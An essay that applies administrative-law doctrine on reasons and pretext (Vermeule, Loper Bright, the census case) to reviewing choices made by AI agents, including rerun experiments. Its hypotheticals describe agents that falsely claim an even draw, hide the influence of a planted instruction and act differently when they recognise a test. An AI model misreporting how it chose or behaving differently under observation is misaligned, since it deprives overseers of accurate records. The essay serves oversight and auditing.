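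These figures don't show that judges would have let careless decisions stand. As Gersen and Vermeule acknowledge, agencies may win because they expect strict review and prepare for it. Government lawyers may also take only their stronger cases to the Supreme Court.

### After *Chevron*

Vermeule wrote when American courts still followed *Chevron* (1984), under which they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. So he could assume that an agency facing uncertainty usually had the legal power to decide either way. Gersen and Vermeule also relied on *Chevron* when they argued that agencies, rather than judges, should decide which factors are relevant if the statute doesn't specify them.

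The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and the Court insisted that every statute has a single best meaning. If so, there is always a reason to prefer one reading of a statute over the others, and an agency can't defend its reading by arguing that two were equally good and it had to pick one.

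In 2010 the D.C. Circuit needed to decide only whether the SEC had reasonably classed fixed indexed annuities as something other than insurance. Today the court would have to decide for itself whether they are insurance. But if the law left the SEC free to choose whether to regulate them, judges would still review that policy choice under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, which *Loper Bright* confirmed is deferential.

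Vermeule's thesis therefore still holds, but for fewer decisions. His forecast has held up less well. According to *Law's Province*, Schuck's 2017 review of Vermeule's book on the subject, Vermeule had no doubt that the long trend towards judicial deference would continue indefinitely.

### What a demand for reasons can expose

The census case shows why judges are reluctant to stop asking for reasons. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Census Bureau recommended using existing government records instead.

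Both methods would have produced errors. With records alone, the Bureau would have had to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people. Adding the question would have cut that number to 13.8 million, but about 500,000 people would have answered wrongly and another 9.5 million answers would have conflicted with the records. The Bureau couldn't measure which set of errors was worse. The Supreme Court held that the evidence supported Ross's choice, even though his own statisticians disagreed with it.

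Ross lost anyway, because the reason he gave didn't explain what he had done. Emails showed that he and his staff began exploring the question shortly after he took office. They tried to get other agencies to request the data and eventually persuaded the Justice Department to do so. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived", Courthouse News reports. According to Justia's summary of *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the law requires genuine justifications that courts and the public can examine.

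Thorlin reports in *Can Agencies Lie?* that the four conservative justices other than Roberts dissented on this point. Still, the majority's approach is useful for judging an AI agent because it separates the choice from the explanation. Ross chose an option that a reasonable official could have chosen, but the Court didn't believe the reason he gave.

Gersen and Vermeule set out when a demand for reasons does any good. If officials have a bad reason, the demand exposes them only if they have no plausible cover for it. If they have a good reason that they can easily state, the demand adds a little work. If their good reason rests on experience that they can't put into words, the demand pushes them to give a different one. Gersen and Vermeule think this last situation is common. The demand has the same effect on an agent that picked, because such an agent has no first-order reason to state.

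But requiring reasons can also improve decisions. An official who expects to explain a choice to a judge has a motive to look for evidence and notice gaps in the argument. Stated reasons also help other people point out mistakes, which they can do only if they know what the official was thinking. An agency that could always answer "we could not know" would lose some of that motive, and its critics would have less reasoning to check.

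### Vermeule's answer on pretext

Vermeule replies that pretext is a general problem, because an official can hide a bad motive behind an invented calculation as easily as behind a claim of uncertainty. He therefore recommends the usual remedies, such as requiring the agency to keep a formal record and answer public comments, letting opponents question its experts, and checking whether its findings fit its conclusions.

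Schuck finds most of Vermeule's argument persuasive but calls this part "much too glancing and superficial". He worries that agencies will learn to supply doubtful or politically motivated second-order reasons, which would defeat even the lenient review that Vermeule favours.

Both have a point. Pretext is a general problem, but a critic has much less to check in a false plea of ignorance than in a false calculation, which contains numbers. The usual remedies can also be slow and expensive. In the census case, the government left the emails out of its first submission. They came to light only after the challengers objected and the government added more than 12,000 pages. Roberts wrote that courts do, and should, review such an extensive record only rarely.

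A reviewer can also look for patterns across cases. Suppose an agency claims ignorance in ten unrelated cases and rules for industry every time. If it had decided each case by tossing a fair coin, the chance of this result would be about one in a thousand. A fixed pessimism weight could legitimately produce the same pattern, but the agency should then be able to show that it adopted the weight before the cases arose.

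The legal scholar Richard Murphy raised a different doubt in a 2015 review for Jotwell. He observed that legal culture encourages "a kind of lying" when officials have run out of reasons but still have to decide, and he asked whether these lies might have benefits that telling the truth about arbitrary decisions would undermine. He didn't specify the benefits, but public confidence is an obvious candidate, since people may accept a ruling more readily if they believe somebody worked out the answer.

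This is a serious question about courts and governments. It is a weaker reason to let an AI agent invent explanations, because people rely on the agent's record to run the plant.

### Officials and AI agents

Vermeule's case for deferring to officials rests on rationality and also on what he calls an institutional solution, in which the law assigns someone to make the decisions that reasons can't settle. Congress gave the Secretary the power to rule on the lizards. Presidents and legislators can tell agencies to be more or less cautious, and the public can judge over time whether agencies have been too bold. An agency that lies to a court will also have to appear before the same judges again.

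No legislature gave the water agent any power, no voter can punish the people who appointed it, and it may not remember the choice when the engineer asks about it. Its authority to pick can come only from the utility, so the engineer should check whether the utility permitted the choice instead of deferring to the agent. If the board approved a pessimism weight of 0.6, or a random draw between certain options, the engineer can give the board some of the deference that Vermeule would give the Secretary.

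If nobody approved that kind of choice, the system lacks permission to make it even when picking is rational, except perhaps in an emergency. A general instruction to keep the plant running probably covers one night's choice, but it doesn't cover the same choice at a hundred plants for a year.

The burden of proof should differ too. Someone who challenges a federal agency must show that it acted arbitrarily, so the agency wins if nobody can tell. A customer who challenged the water agent under that rule would probably lose, because the utility and the agent's developer hold the logs, the instructions and the software. It seems fairer to make the utility and the developer show how the agent chose.

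An AI agent is, however, much easier to judge than an official in one respect. An engineer can come close to putting the agent back in its original situation, with the same file, to see whether it makes the same decision. Nobody can do this with the Secretary's 2006 ruling.

### Running the agent again

To rerun a choice, the engineer needs everything the agent had when it chose, including the same model version, its instructions and notes, the table, its search results, and settings such as sampling temperature. The engineer then starts the agent from that point many times, with its tools disconnected so that it can't treat water or buy anything.

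| What the engineer changes | Expected result if the agent's account is true | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The same option every time if it followed a fixed rule, or the stated proportions if it drew lots | It didn't use that rule or lottery |
| The order of the options | No change | Position affects the choice |
| An irrelevant detail, such as a supplier's name | No change | That detail affects the choice |
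| A relevant detail, such as one supplier's price | A switch to an offer that has become clearly better | The agent overlooks good reasons |
| A suspicious instruction, which the engineer deletes | No change | The instruction affects the choice |

The last of these changes is the most useful for detecting pretext, which took a lawsuit in the census case. Suppose the agent's instructions include a line in favour of the company that sells treatment chemicals. The agent reports that the evidence was balanced and that the line played no part. But it treats the water in 90 of 100 reruns with the line and in only 50 of 100 without it. A gap that large would hardly ever arise by chance, so the engineer has good evidence that the line influenced the agent, despite its denial.

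The engineer should compare the results with what the agent claimed. If the agent reported only that it picked an option and didn't know why, finding that position influenced the choice is consistent with that report, because something has to determine which option it picks. The same finding would contradict a claim that it drew lots or that it chose the more reliable supplier.

Reruns show what the agent tends to do from a given starting point, but they don't prove what caused one particular choice. The original model may no longer be available, since the developer could have withdrawn it or changed it without telling the utility. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently, so the reruns should look like ordinary work. If the agent gives a new explanation during a rerun, the engineer shouldn't assume it explains the original choice.

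### An even draw that wasn't

Suppose an AI purchasing agent must choose between two equally good suppliers, Alder and Birch. It chooses Alder and reports that it picked at random with equal odds. An engineer reruns the choice 100 times with Alder listed first, as it was originally, and the agent chooses Alder 70 times.

If the draw were even, the agent would choose Alder between 40 and 60 times in about 96% of such tests, and 70 or more times in only about one test in 25,000. The engineer can therefore reject the agent's claim. The agent's real rate of choosing Alder from this list is probably between 60% and 78%.

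The engineer doesn't yet know whether the agent favours Alder or whichever supplier comes first. To find out, the engineer puts Birch first and runs the agent another 100 times.

| Alder chosen when listed first | Alder chosen when listed second | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | The agent favours the first position |
| 70 | 70 | The agent favours Alder |
| 70 | 50 | The agent favours both, by about 10 points each |

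Suppose Alder wins 30 times when it is second. Then the order of the list affected the choice, and the agent's report of an even draw was false. But the utility lost nothing, because the suppliers were equally good, so the engineer has no reason to cancel the purchase. The engineer should correct the record and have a separate program make such draws in future. Birch has a stronger complaint than the utility, particularly if many customers use the same agent and Alder always comes first on their lists.

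A smaller bias takes many more reruns to find. At the usual 5% significance level, the engineer needs about 50 reruns for an 80% chance of detecting bias in an agent that chooses the first supplier 70% of the time, and nearly 800 if the agent chooses it 55% of the time. An even split wouldn't prove the agent's claim, because a bias may appear only in conditions that the engineer didn't reproduce, such as very large orders.

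### When agencies use AI

Government agencies have begun to use AI systems, so judges may have to apply the American test to choices that they helped to make. Several lawyers discussed this in a symposium on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog. In one contribution, *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese describes asking ChatGPT whether the EPA should tighten its limit on ozone in the air. ChatGPT recommended lowering the limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion and gave plausible reasons.

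Coglianese argues that the EPA couldn't lawfully adopt the new limit on that basis alone. It would have to review the health evidence, compare alternative limits and explain its judgement. Coglianese doesn't object in principle to an agency relying on an AI tool that has passed proper tests, and thinks an agency would almost certainly be acting arbitrarily if it deliberately ignored a tool that had proved better than people. But a track record can't validate advice about a decision as unusual as a national ozone limit.

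Coglianese also describes a real case in which staff at the Department of Government Efficiency, set up by the Trump administration to cut spending, used a language model to find contracts in the veterans' health system that were not "directly supporting patient care". They treated those contracts as candidates for cancellation, although some were for critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says". The staff could not have used uncertainty as an excuse, because people who knew the hospitals could have told them what the equipment was for.

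Coglianese's argument is compatible with Vermeule's coin toss if the agency reviews the health evidence first. Suppose the EPA does the full analysis and finds no reason to prefer either 60 or 61 as the limit. Vermeule would let it toss a coin at that point. Tossing a coin would also be better than asking ChatGPT, because people might mistake ChatGPT's answer for a scientific judgement.

Ping argues in *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results* that an AI tool must use the evidence accurately and be no more biased than a person to satisfy the courts. Its explanations must describe how it actually reached the decision, in enough detail for someone else to replicate the result. American courts generally don't let an agency defend a decision with reasons it thought of afterwards, and Ping would hold AI tools to the same standard. Ping doubts that a model's written reasoning is faithful enough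 to meet it.

A lottery run by a program can meet the requirement of replication if the program saves the random number it used. Anyone who runs it again with that number will get the same result, whereas a new draw may give a different one. Such a lottery could meet Ping's standard more easily than a language model's essay about why one supplier was better.

Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, propose that courts look harder at an agency's use of AI when Congress has given the agency broad discretion, when AI does substantive work such as drafting a rule, or when the subject affects people's rights or safety. They are less concerned about agencies using AI to summarise documents or find facts that their staff could check.

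Orbea and Froude's point about broad discretion reverses the usual pattern, in which judges tend to defer more when Congress has left an agency more room. In the census case, Roberts described the Secretary's task as partly the "weighing of incommensurables under conditions of uncertainty", and treated that as a reason to leave the choice to him. Orbea and Froude would treat the same description as a warning if an AI system had done the weighing.

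The proposal rests partly on the claim that AI systems can't yet consider evidence and give reasons, which looks too strong now that such systems prove difficult theorems. A better basis is that judges let officials weigh values that nobody can rank because Congress chose those officials to do it. An official who passes the weighing to a language model has given it to something Congress didn't choose. The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on the Uinta Basin railway told judges to respect an agency's choices about how far to investigate. That ruling protects the agency's own judgement, so it may not help an agency that let a model make those choices.

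### What should condemn a choice

Most of the findings that a reviewer of an AI agent is likely to make fall clearly on one side or the other.

| Finding | Does it condemn the choice? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose a dominated option | Yes | It had a better option whatever the facts turned out to be |
| It skipped a cheap test that would have arrived in time and could have changed its choice | Yes | Reasons had not yet run out |
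| A hidden instruction or forbidden factor changed the choice | Yes | Nobody entitled to decide had approved that influence |
| Nobody had authorised it to pick in such cases | Yes, except in an emergency | Rationality is no substitute for permission |
| It had no first-order reason | No | It had to choose something |
| The opposite choice would have been just as defensible | No | This is true whenever reasons run out |
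| The reviewer would have been more cautious, or less | No | The people entitled to set the pessimism weight had set it |
| A better option existed but would have cost too much to find | No | The agent was right to stop looking |
| The choice turned out badly | No | The agent didn't have that information |

A false explanation is harder to classify. In the census case, the Supreme Court refused to uphold the decision on a contrived reason, although the evidence could have supported the decision. This strictness makes sense for officials, who can choose whether to tell the truth and may be more careful if they expect a court to reject a false reason. The engineer can't deter the water agent this way or undo the treatment. If the agent invented a reason for a choice that the board's rule also supported, the engineer should reject the explanation, correct the record and fix the agent, but accept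 the choice. If the invented reason concealed a forbidden influence, the engineer should reject the choice too.

A bad result may be the hardest thing for reviewers to disregard. If the laboratory reports that the contaminant was harmless, treating the water will have yielded 50 when waiting would have yielded 100, and customers may ask why the utility wasted their money. The report is an excellent reason to wait the next time the same contaminant appears, but the agent didn't have it at 11 p.m.
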